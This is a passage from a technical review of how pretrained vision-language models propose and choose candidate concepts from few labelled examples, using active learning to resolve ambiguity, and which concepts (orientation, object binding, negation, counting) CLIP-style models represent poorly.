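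The prompt contained either 30 labelled examples or only a description of the task. The best hypothesis for each task averaged 68.6% accuracy in both conditions. On the X-rays, accuracy was slightly higher without examples (75.9%) than with them (74.7%). Two other models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did about as well without examples. For hotel reviews, GPT-4o wrote in almost the same words both times that genuine reviews mention good and bad points.

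Liu and colleagues then reversed the labels. Average accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 65.2%, and in a second prompt format from 67.9% to 67.5%. Hypotheses that described the reversed concepts would have scored about 31%. In a smaller test, GPT-4o received six texts presented as positive in sentiment and had to say which supported its hypothesis. When five of the six were actually negative, it usually cited only the positive one.

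These results are weak evidence against the idea that a model learns a concept from examples, because the prompts named the concept. GPT-4o was told to look for pneumonia, so it didn't need the labels to work out which concept was meant, just as a radiologist could list the signs of pneumonia without seeing 30 X-rays. In Ellis's number game, the model wasn't given the concept's name, and predictions were poor when it proposed rules without seeing the numbers.

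Thirty examples also provide little evidence about rules that are right only two-thirds of the time. If a rule is right in 65% of cases, its accuracy on 30 examples has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, so the sample can't reliably distinguish it from a rule that is right in 60% of cases.

The reversed labels are stronger evidence. On average they would contradict that rule 19.5 times and agree with it 10.5 times, which favours the opposite rule by

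*(0.65 / 0.35)⁹ ≈ 260 to 1*.

But few people would assign a probability as high as 1 in 260 to the idea that personal attacks make a comment healthier. They would be more likely to conclude that someone had mixed up the labels. Ignoring the labels is a mistake only if the labeller really meant something that unlikely.

Accuracy may also understate the labels' influence. Reversing the labels lowered accuracy with a single hypothesis by only about 4.5 points, but it affected nearly half of the predictions on hotel reviews when the classifier used all the hypotheses together. The classifier was also given a description of the task, so it could have compensated for a bad hypothesis. Liu and colleagues removed that description and still found little difference between hypotheses written with and without examples, but they didn't repeat this check with reversed labels.

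Labelled data did help in choosing among hypotheses. GPT-4o revised its hypotheses over three rounds, seeing no examples, only how accurate each hypothesis had been on a validation set, and average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.4%. This fits the procedure of proposing candidates first and then checking them against the labels.

### Changing only the negative examples

The Gavagai Benchmark, from Ogata and colleagues, gives a model one positive picture and a few negative ones without naming the concept. The model then has to label new pictures.

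Let *V(I)* be the set of visual attributes in picture *I*. A concept is a set of one or more attributes, and a picture shows the concept if it has all of them. The positive picture *I⁺* therefore leaves every non-empty subset of *V(I⁺)* as a candidate. A negative picture eliminates a candidate if it has all of that candidate's attributes, so the survivors are

*H = { h ⊆ V(I⁺) : h is not empty, and h ⊄ V(I⁻) for every negative I⁻ }*,

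where ⊄ means "is not contained in". The examples decide a new picture if all the survivors give it the same label. They don't have to single out one concept.

Suppose the positive picture shows a camel covered in plain feathers. Its three attributes have seven non-empty subsets. A negative picture of a horse with the same plain feathers eliminates "feathered", "plain" and "feathered and plain". Four candidates survive:

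- "camel"
- "feathered camel"
- "plain camel"
- "plain feathered camel"

All four reject a feathered squirrel. A woolly camel with tiger stripes is still undecided, because only "camel" accepts it.

The synthetic part of the benchmark combines eight animal shapes, five textures and five patterns. Human checkers approved 1,103 of 1,600 generated pictures, and Ogata and colleagues built 1,809 small tests from the approved ones. Each test has one to five negatives and eight new pictures, two of which are positive. The same positive picture and new pictures appear in three versions, where the concept is the shape, the texture or the pattern, and only the negatives and the correct answers change.

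This design penalises a model that ignores the negatives. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative pictures. A model that always classified by shape would score 1 when shape was the concept. In the other two versions it would miss both positive pictures and wrongly accept two of the six negative ones, scoring 1/3, so its overall average would be 0.56.

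Three frozen image encoders, including CLIP, did only a little better than that, scoring about 0.61. They accepted a new picture if it was more similar to the positive example than to the negatives on average. They scored 0.70–0.75 on shape but only 0.53–0.60 on texture and pattern, which such encoders tend to represent weakly.

Current commercial VLMs did much better, especially with a hint. The hint named the categories of shape, texture and pattern, and said that exactly one of them defined the concept:

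| | Labels only | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 |

Ogata and colleagues take the gain as evidence that even strong models struggle to work out which hypotheses to consider. But the scores without the hint are more impressive than they look. A model that gave the four camel candidates equal votes would reject the woolly striped camel by three to one. It would label every new picture negative and score 0.50 without making a logical error. To score above 0.7, a model has to use the negatives and prefer a single attribute to a combination. That preference can't come from the labels, so it must come from the model's prior.

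### Naming the categories or ruling out combinations

The hint combines two pieces of information. In an appendix, Ogata and colleagues tested them separately on six open-weight models, though not on GPT or Gemini. Every prompt in this comparison said that one hidden rule explained the labels. The largest three models scored as follows:

| | No further hint | Only one property matters | Categories named, combinations allowed | Both |
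|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.631 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.590 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.659 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.601 | 0.617 |

Naming the categories helped Gemma and Qwen even when combinations were still possible and the labels did not settle which pictures were positive. On its own, ruling out combinations helped Qwen but made Gemma worse. Neither change made much difference to InternVL, and the three smaller models stayed between 0.50 and 0.59 with every prompt. Adding a full list of the possible shapes, textures and patterns did not consistently improve results further.

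For two of the models, then, part of the difficulty was knowing which properties to compare. The commercial models gained far more from the full hint, about 0.16 to 0.17, but nobody knows how much of that gain came from each of the hint's two parts. They may have needed only to be told that combinations didn't count.

### Seeing the attributes and using them

A model can fail this test by misreading the pictures or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it sees. Ogata and colleagues separated the two by replacing the pictures with text. The first version gave the model's own readings of the attributes, the second gave the true attributes, and the third gave the true attributes and the rule. The *perception gap* is the improvement from the first version to the second, and the *reasoning gap* is the improvement from the second to the third.

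| | Own readings | True attributes | Rule given | Perception gap | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.041 |

All three models could apply a rule perfectly once they had it. InternVL mostly misread the pictures, while Qwen mostly failed to infer the rule. Gemma's case is less clear because the two gaps aren't quite comparable. Correcting the attributes does little for a model that can't use them. Ogata and colleagues therefore also gave each model's own readings of the pictures to a program that eliminates candidates without error. This raised Gemma's score to 0.793, less than the 0.849 it reached with the true attributes, so perception limits it at least as much as reasoning does.

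Gemma was particularly weak at combining evidence. Given the true attributes as text, it scored 0.954 when a single negative example eliminated both rival attributes, but 0.717 when it had to combine two negative examples that each eliminated one. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, working from pictures with the hint, scored only 0.022 and 0.004 lower in the second case.

A procedure called Hypothesize–Eliminate–Apply (HEA) helps by giving each step its own request to the model:

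1. Describe each labelled picture.
2. List up to four aspects in which the pictures differ.
3. Propose up to five candidate rules.
4. Check every candidate on every labelled picture with a yes-or-no question, and keep the one with the most correct answers.
5. Check whether the new picture fits that candidate.

HEA uses no hint about the attributes. Compared with just showing the labelled pictures, it raised Qwen's score from 0.551 to 0.693, InternVL's from 0.584 to 0.660 and Gemma's from 0.605 to 0.658. Qwen and InternVL scored higher with HEA than with the full hint. Asking for similar reasoning in a single answer gave only 0.595 for Qwen, 0.552 for InternVL and 0.625 for Gemma.

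If several candidates tie in the fourth step, the program keeps only the one that the model proposed first, which is a problem for anyone who wants a list. "Camel" and "plain camel" could both classify every labelled picture correctly, and the model's prior would then determine which one is kept, with no record of the tie. A labeller needs to see that ambiguity, and the program could report it without extra computation.

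### Species that are new to the model

The second part of the benchmark uses 297 species, mostly animals, that biologists have formally described since 2025. Their names are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The negative examples come from the same phylum, class, order, family or genus, so they range from very different organisms to close relatives.

Without any hint, GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 0.862 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.852. Both scored above 0.92 against other members of the phylum but only about 0.76 against members of the same genus. The frozen encoders averaged 0.72 to 0.78, much better than on the synthetic pictures. This is probably because members of a species look alike overall, so the encoders' measure of similarity suits the task. That measure was misleading in the synthetic tests whenever the concept was a texture or pattern.

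Species are hard to tell apart in words, so HEA used cropped pictures of body parts as its candidates here. In one case it identified a barbel, a whisker-like organ near a fish's mouth, and classified every new picture correctly. Average scores rose slightly for Qwen and Gemma but fell for InternVL. When the species being compared belonged to the same genus, HEA barely changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores and lowered InternVL's from 0.734 to 0.654.

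This is good evidence that a model can learn a category it has no name for, but weaker evidence about properties the model has never learned to represent, because a new species of fish may still have a familiar kind of barbel.

### Proposing a rule and choosing it

Bongard problems, which Mikhail Bongard published in 1970, are even closer to the labeller's situation. Six drawings on the left share a property that six on the right lack, and the solver has to say what it is. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) tested o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, which solved 43 of the 100 problems on average. When asked only to list possible rules, it included the right one for 72 problems, so it could evidently propose many correct rules that it failed to choose.

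o1 also had trouble choosing when the answer was in front of it. Given a list of the rules for all 100 problems, it picked the right one 57 times, and with only ten options it picked the right one 91 times. So a long list that includes the intended concept may still need an independent check of each candidate.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, added such a check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, proposed 12 rules for each problem. The system then tested each rule by writing a program to classify the drawings. If no program worked well, it asked the model directly. The check raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 51, compared with a human average of 47.

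One remaining failure involved a triangle on the concave side of an arc. The model did well on other problems about triangles and about concavity, but it never proposed this combination, so the check could not find it. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) also found that generating hypotheses was a bottleneck in puzzles about lists.

Half of the 12 proposals in the Bongard experiment came from prompts that included the solutions to the three preceding problems. These gave the model some help beyond the drawings, because Bongard arranged the problems so that each prepares the solver for later ones. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorised answers by swapping the two sides of each problem. Accuracy at classifying drawings with a given rule barely changed, from 0.835 to 0.838. A model that had memorised the pair "triangles" and "quadrilaterals"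 would still pass this test, so memory could have contributed.

A program can build combinations that the model doesn't propose. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM to list the objects, properties and actions relevant to the labelled pictures. A search then combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and ranks the results by how many labels they reproduce. The labels therefore determine which combination ranks first, although the vocabulary still depends on the model's prior. For one small VLM, the method raised average accuracy on five datasets from 57.4% to 70.9%.

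The search can't go beyond that vocabulary. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) shows this in a game where players infer a hidden rule about coloured blocks by building test scenes. A program with a full language for the rules won 95.5% of games and failed only on the one rule its language couldn't express. GPT-5 mini, which used no such language, won 44.5%. People won 73.3% on a subset of the games, and they could work out the rule that the program's language couldn't express.

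### Useful prior or stubborn habit?

These findings can be read in two ways. The first reading is that a strong prior makes learning from a few examples possible. The counting arguments show that such a prior is necessary, and the preference for "camel" over "plain feathered camel" shows why it is useful. The second is that the model relies on its prior instead of the examples, as GPT-4o seemed to do when someone reversed the labels.

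Other experiments fit the second reading better. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five VLMs pictures with invented names. The models readily used a new name for an object unlike anything real, but often used the usual word for a familiar object, such as a chair that the caption called a "blomwich". According to *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many VLMs keep their answer about a visual illusion even after an edit to the picture changes the correct answer.

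But a reluctance to rename chairs is reasonable, and children show it too. The two readings predict different behaviour only when the labels contradict the habit and nothing in the prompt names the concept.

If the model's preference works like a Bayesian prior, the number of examples should matter. Suppose a model starts out favouring shape over texture by 1,000 to 1, and each new example favours texture by 2 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, ten independent examples are enough to reverse the preference, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the preference is only a habit, the model's answers will stay much the same however many examples it is given. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of a fixed number of examples and named the task, so their main result can't distinguish a prior from a habit.

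The Gavagai results suggest that the hypotheses come from the examples, at least for the strongest models tested. With the hint, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon scored above 0.9 when the concept was texture and above 0.8 when it was pattern. The positive picture was the same as when the concept was shape, so the models must have been using the negative examples. The evidence is less clear for open-weight models, several of which scored below the 0.56 that a fixed preference for shape would give.

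The labeller needs the intended concept to be among those the model proposes. One way to test this is to label photographs by an unusual concept, such as whether the horizon tilts to the left, and see whether the model proposes it without being told the rule. If it doesn't, adding more labelled photographs would show whether the model needed more evidence or couldn't propose the concept at all.

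## How does a list of candidates help to detect and resolve ambiguity?

A program can compare the candidates on unlabelled pictures to warn the labeller that the examples are ambiguous and to choose the next picture to label. This works well if the list includes the intended concept, but otherwise the program can be wrong and give no warning.

### Where the candidates disagree

Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, defines the *region of disagreement* of a set of classifiers *H* as

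*DIS(H) = { x : some h₁ and h₂ in H have h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) }*.

For the four rules that fit the tank labels, the region consists of dark tanks and bright forests. If any unlabelled picture falls in it, the program can flag the dataset as ambiguous before anyone labels that picture.

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner built a learning procedure on this idea in 1994. The procedure goes through the unlabelled pictures one at a time. If all the remaining candidates give a picture the same label, the procedure assigns that label. If any two disagree, a person labels the picture and the procedure discards the candidates that were wrong. As long as the list included the intended concept and the person makes no mistakes, the procedure never discards that concept, so every label it assigns is correct.

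A single classifier's uncertainty can miss a dark tank, but a program with both "tank" and "bright" on its list would ask about it.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. These systems can reach the right answers while attaching the wrong meanings to their internal concepts. Their uncertainty estimates often reveal little about which concepts are wrong. Methods designed for this problem give more useful estimates, so people need to label fewer concepts to correct the meanings.

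### Which picture to ask about

Some pictures in the region of disagreement are more useful than others. Suppose eight equally likely candidates remain. If four of them accept a picture, its label eliminates four candidates either way. If only one accepts it, a positive label eliminates seven, but seven times out of eight the label will be negative and eliminate just one. When a share *p* of the candidates accepts a picture, its label provides on average

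*−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

bits of information. This is 1 bit for the even split and 0.54 bits for the split of one against seven. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, prove that an even split is best for any yes-or-no question when the candidates are equally likely.

Identifying one of *K* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *K* bits, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit. The program therefore needs at least log₂ *K* labels on average, or three for eight candidates and about ten for 1,000. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) gives a related bound from 1993 for learners that need only be approximately right. That bound applies to any method that relies on yes-or-no answers, however it chooses the questions.

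Finding the right candidate may take more labels than the bound, because the available pictures may not split the candidates evenly. If every picture fits just one of the eight candidates, it takes about 4.4 labels on average. With suitable pictures, doubling the list requires only one more label. A labeller who can read the candidates could also pick one from the whole list in a single answer, although Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that reading every candidate demands a lot of a user.

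Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the approach on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions about animals. In each round, a language model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and wrote five possible questions. The program asked the question that split the 20 animals most evenly. This method found the right animal sooner than letting the model choose questions without a list. Treating the animals as equally likely worked much better than weighting them by the model's probabilities, which the researchers attribute to bias in those probabilities. The advantage of using the list was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and both models are now old.

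Such methods need extra calls to the model before every question. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) avoids these calls by training a language model to ask good questions directly. The skill did not transfer to task types left out of training.

### Pretrained models that choose their own queries

A pretrained model can sometimes find informative pictures without an explicit list of candidate concepts. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BiT, an image model pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, on 40 labelled Waterbirds pictures. They then selected the five pictures the model was least confident about for a person to label, and retrained the model with the new labels. They repeated this until they had added 320 labelled pictures. For comparison, they trained the same model on randomly chosen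 pictures.

They tested both on pictures where the background gave no clue to the kind of bird, and ran similar experiments on three other datasets, using a pretrained language model for the reviews:

| Dataset | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Labels needed to match random choice's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | one-fifth as many |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
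| People, usually near buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

Most of the Waterbirds gain came from birds whose background didn't match their habitat, where accuracy rose by 25 points. When Tamkin and colleagues repeated the image experiments with networks that had no pretraining, choosing images by uncertainty either didn't help or made the results worse.

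The pretrained models selected pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds for labelling far more often than chance would predict, while the network without pretraining selected pictures with water in the background, whatever the bird. The pretrained models' advantage over random choice grew as mismatched pictures became rarer in the training data.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making both the bird and the background easy to read from the features. They trained linear probes to distinguish the four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy was 40.2% with pretrained features and 31.1% without pretraining, compared with 25% by chance. They call the pretrained features "far more linearly separable", but 40.2% is still low, so the result only modestly supports their explanation.

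The experiment was also easier than the tank problem, because the model usually had some evidence against relying on the background. With 5% of the training pictures mismatched, a random sample of 40 starting pictures would include two mismatched ones on average and would have only about a 13% chance of including none. The unlabelled pictures also included exceptions whose labels the model could request. On two datasets unlike ImageNet, microscope images of tissue and satellite photographs, even the pretrained model did no better than random choice, or did worse.

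### Results with newer methods

The benefit can disappear on ordinary data. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) compared ways of choosing pictures to label from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Choosing by uncertainty gave a classification accuracy of 51.1% and choosing at random gave 50.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. This fits the earlier finding that the gain depends on how ambiguous the data are, since COCO has no built-in confound like the one in Waterbirds.

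*Active Learning of Robust Models* tested uncertainty sampling on data that did have such a confound, using the pretrained vision transformer DINO. In one experiment, the task was to classify handwritten digits whose colour usually went with the label. The 4,000 unlabelled pictures came from four sources, and one source, with 10% of the pictures, reversed the usual colours. The paper's own method averages the model's uncertainty over each source and then requests labels from the most uncertain one. The number of labels needed was as follows:

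| Worst-group accuracy | Most uncertain source | Most uncertain pictures | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67 | 350 | not reached |
| 70% | 106 | 736 | not reached |
| 80% | 427 | not reached | not reached |

Asking about the most uncertain individual pictures still beat random choice, as Tamkin and colleagues had found, but it was inefficient. Averaging uncertainty across each source helps because a source full of exceptions can have high average uncertainty even if the model is confidently wrong about many of its pictures. In the tank example, the sources might be different photographers or days. The advantage of averaging shrank when each source contained a mixture of usual and reversed colours.

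Finding the right pictures may still not be enough, because a few new labels carry little weight in a large training set (Chew and Wang, 2026, *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). Five dark tanks added to 995 other pictures make up 0.5% of the training loss, and a large network can memorise them without changing how it classifies anything else. Chew and Wang keep the new pictures separate and train the network so that learning from the old pictures also improves its answers on the new ones. This raised accuracy on the exceptions in Waterbirds by up to 29.9%. An explicit list of candidates avoids the problem, since a single correct label for a dark tank eliminates "bright" however many other labels there are.

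### When the intended concept is missing

Suppose the labeller meant "camouflaged vehicle", but the list contains only "tank" and "bright". The positive examples are bright pictures of camouflaged tanks, and the negative examples are dark pictures of empty forest. Both candidates fit all the labels. The program would treat new pictures as follows:

| New picture | "Tank" | "Bright" | Intended label | What the program does |
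|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, camouflaged tank | yes | no | yes | asks, then discards "bright" |
| Bright, camouflaged truck | no | yes | yes | asks, then discards "tank" |
| Bright, white tank | yes | yes | no | fills in "yes" |
| Dark, camouflaged truck | no | no | yes | fills in "no" |

In the last two rows the candidates agree, so the program reports no ambiguity and gets the label wrong. Adding "tank and bright" and "tank or bright" to the list wouldn't help, because they give the same answers as the other two candidates on both pictures.

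The order of the pictures matters too. If the dark, camouflaged tank comes first, its label leaves "tank" as the only candidate. The region of disagreement is then empty, so the program never requests a label for the bright truck, which would have ruled out "tank". It labels every remaining picture by the wrong concept and may use these labels to train another classifier.

Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, observed something similar in the number game. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rules, and a program chose which numbers to ask about based on how much information it expected to gain. In one run the correct rule was "multiples of 4". After learning that 64 and 32 belonged to the concept, the program gave "powers of 2" a probability that rounded to 100%. It then asked about 22 and 77, which fit neither rule. Only the next query, 36, refuted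 "powers of 2".

Their formula probably contributed to this overconfidence, because it treats positive examples as random draws from the concept, as Ellis's does. Up to 100, there are 7 powers of 2 and 26 multiples of 4 (counting zero), so each positive answer multiplied the odds of "powers of 2" over "multiples of 4" by 26/7, or about 3.7. But the program had chosen 64 and 32 itself, so the answers should not have changed the odds.

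Choosing queries by expected information identified ten of 12 rules within 50 queries, and choosing them at random identified nine. No method found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2". Chari and Pattanaik conclude that good queries can't make up for a model that almost never proposes the right rule.

### Ways to notice the omission

Labels that rule out every candidate are the clearest sign that the list omits the intended concept. In the tank example, labels for the dark, camouflaged tank and the bright, camouflaged truck would together rule out both candidates. To get both labels, the program has to keep asking about pictures that the original candidates classify differently, even after only one candidate remains. These questions can't reveal an omission if the remaining candidate classifies all those pictures correctly.

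The labeller may make mistakes. If 5% of labels are wrong, ten labels have a 40% chance of including at least one mistake, so a single contradiction is weak evidence against a candidate. The chance of three or more mistakes is only about 1%.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies a softer version of this test to a robot arm. The robot estimates how well each of its hypotheses about a person's goal explains the person's movements. If none explains them well, the robot learns less from those movements. The paper warns that a rich set of hypotheses may always contain one that fits, even when the correct one is missing. The method also can't distinguish a robot that lacks the right goal from one that has a wrong model of how people behave.

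Long lists have the same weakness, because some irrelevant candidates will fit a few labels by luck. With 768 features, at least one linear probe would almost always fit all 20 labels.

Even when the labels rule out every candidate on the list, the replacements may be poor. In Chari and Pattanaik's experiments, an informative answer often eliminated most of the candidates, and Gemini then proposed many invalid or overly specific rules. For the four easiest rules, choosing queries by expected information took 23 queries in total, while choosing them at random took 11.

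**Active learning that allows for a wrong hypothesis class** discards candidates more cautiously. Hanneke describes *agnostic* methods, which look for a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one in the class, even if none is perfect. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) analyses a version that keeps a larger set of candidates to avoid eliminating a good approximation to the truth. Its guarantee holds only if the approximation error is no larger than the error the user will accept, and the paper leaves the general case open.

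These methods protect against discarding "tank" because of a few contradictory labels, but they can't produce "camouflaged vehicle". They may not reveal how wrong "tank" is either. If both candidates misclassify bright, white tanks, those pictures don't affect which candidate is better, so a method that requests labels only where candidates disagree will skip them.

**Random checks** cover the pictures on which all the candidates agree. A person labels pictures picked at random from the unlabelled ones, and the program compares those labels with its own. If the surviving candidate mislabels 5% of pictures, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whereas choosing between "tank" and "bright" took one label. Hanneke notes that checking a classifier can take many more labels than learning it. Random checks can find errors even when nobody knows which concept is missing, but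 they can't find an error that never appears in the available pictures.

**Lists from several differently trained models** can supply the missing candidate. If another model's list includes "camouflaged vehicle", then white tanks and dark, camouflaged trucks enter the region of disagreement, and the program will include them in its questions. The models need to differ in ways that affect which concepts they learn, such as in their training data. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of missing the intended concept. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% if the misses are independent, but still 20% if the misses have the same cause.

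The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many concepts both lists miss, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one model proposes 12 plausible concepts, another proposes 10, and six appear on both lists. If the lists are independent samples from the same set of concepts, the estimated size of that set is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different concepts, so about four are missing. But models trained on similar data tend to propose the same concepts, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If neither model can represent the intended concept, the lists might still match perfectly, and the estimate would then be zero missing concepts.

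## Which concepts do pretrained models represent poorly?

Three kinds of blind spot can keep the intended concept off the list and so hide an ambiguity. Each has its own test:

| Blind spot | Test result | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| The features don't encode the concept | No probe finds it | Left and right, in CLIP's summary of a picture |
| The features encode it, but not linearly | Linear probes fail and a nonlinear probe works | Whether two patches belong to the same object |
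| The features encode it, but descriptions don't reach it | A probe works and phrases for the concept fail | Which of two objects is the red one |

Nobody can try every possible probe, so repeated failures are evidence, but not proof, that a concept is absent. Probing also requires many labelled examples of the concept, usually far more than the labeller has, so the labeller has to rely on other people's experiments with similar concepts.

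### Pictures with almost the same features

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a way to find blind spots without choosing a concept first. A program finds pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. People then identify the visible difference and write a question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%.

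People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the VLMs tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing on the pairs. The differences within the pairs fell into nine groups, including orientation, viewpoint and counting. In a version of the test for CLIP-style models, more training data and larger networks helped with only two groups, colour and the state of an object. None of the ten models scored above 26.7% on orientation, but these figures are rough because each group has only 15 pairs.

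A probe with enough labels could still separate two CLIP embeddings with a similarity of 0.95. If the embeddings have length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, so a boundary between them can have a margin of at most 0.16. But by the limit *R²/γ²* derived earlier, requiring only this margin might still allow every possible labelling of 40 images, so it wouldn't necessarily shorten the list for 20 labels at all. A stricter requirement would shorten the list but exclude the concept. A method that lists candidates can therefore miss a faintly encoded concept, even if a probe trained on thousands of labels finds it easily.

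Later results confirmed that CLIP's image encoder had kept some of the differences between the paired images. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested three VLMs that pass the output of a frozen CLIP image encoder to a language model. These VLMs scored 31–50% on MMVP's pairs, while CLIP scored 14%.

### Where things are and what belongs to what

The same researchers used pairs of photographs that differ only in the position of an object, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the pictures but got both pictures right in only 1.9% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. CLIP did worse because it nearly always scored the same caption higher for both pictures, so it got one right and one wrong. LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with the same encoder, got 93.2% of pairs right.

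CLIP's encoder produces a summary vector for the whole picture and 576 vectors for small patches. CLIP compares captions with only the summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors. Li, Koh and Du trained their own versions of LLaVA-1.5 and got 68.9% of pairs right with the patch vectors but only 8.7% with the summary vector. A method that fits probes to CLIP's summary vector would therefore probably miss the concept "tank to the left of the road", whereas one that uses the patch vectors might propose it.

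CLIP's summary vector does better at recording which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used computer-generated scenes with two objects. When CLIP chose between captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", it was right 50–56% of the time, about the same as guessing. But linear probes on the image vectors identified a given object's colour or other attribute with 95–99% accuracy, compared with 12–25% for guessing, even for combinations that were not in the probes' training data.

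A control experiment made it unlikely that the probes were relying only on which colours and shapes were present. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise every attribute in a scene without linking it to an object. Probes on those encoders' image vectors reached only 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP on the same scenes. So CLIP's image features contain the concept "the cube is red", but encoding a phrase with its text encoder doesn't pick that concept out.

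Some relations can't be read linearly at all. Suppose a probe has to decide whether two patches, with features *x* and *y*, belong to the same object. The order of the patches shouldn't matter, so a linear probe gives them the score *w · x + w · y + b*. Now take patches *a₁* and *a₂* from one tank and *b₁* and *b₂* from another. Whatever the weights,

*score(a₁, a₂) + score(b₁, b₂) = score(a₁, b₁) + score(a₂, b₂)*,

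because both sides add up the same four patches. The scores on the left should both be positive and those on the right both negative, which is impossible. This is the same obstacle that kept linear probes from reproducing "tank exactly when bright".

A quadratic probe avoids the problem by multiplying features of one patch by features of the other. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) found that such a probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2 and 82.9% on CLIP. On MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, it reached 76.3%, not much better than the 72.6% from always answering "different objects". *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal in DINO and CLIP weakens, but never disappears, as the patches get further apart. It is therefore weaker for large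 objects.

### Negation

CLIP-style models are still poor at negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, asked models to choose among four descriptions of a picture. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named things that were present, but only 3% when the correct description said that something was absent. Some wrong options said that an object in the picture was absent, and CLIP tended to match the object's name and ignore the "not". A network with seven times as many parameters did no better. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports scores of 26–35% for three newer or specialised models on such questions, where guessing scores 25%.

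A likely reason pretrained models represent negation poorly is that web captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of captions in the training data contain a negation.

The text encoder does represent the negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers that distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a classifier could pass it by detecting words such as "no". More convincingly, shifting the encoder's internal vectors in the direction that the classifier had found raised the share of negated queries with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3%. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) also found that adding "not" moves the text vectors of different concepts in similar directions.

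VLMs that generate text are much better at this. Sammani and colleagues used one, Qwen3-VL, to judge whether each retrieved picture contained the unwanted object.

A program that lists candidate concepts can easily work around CLIP's weakness with negation. It can get "no tank" by reversing the answers for "tank", and "tank without camouflage" by combining the scores for "tank" and "camouflage". The weakness matters only if the program uses CLIP to score the negated phrase itself.

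### Counting, and right features with wrong answers

Counting ability varies enormously among current VLMs. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, measured how many dots a model could count while staying at least 80% accurate. They also tested the models on photographs. The table shows five of their nine models, answering directly with a number:

| | Range for dots | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
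|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51.0% |
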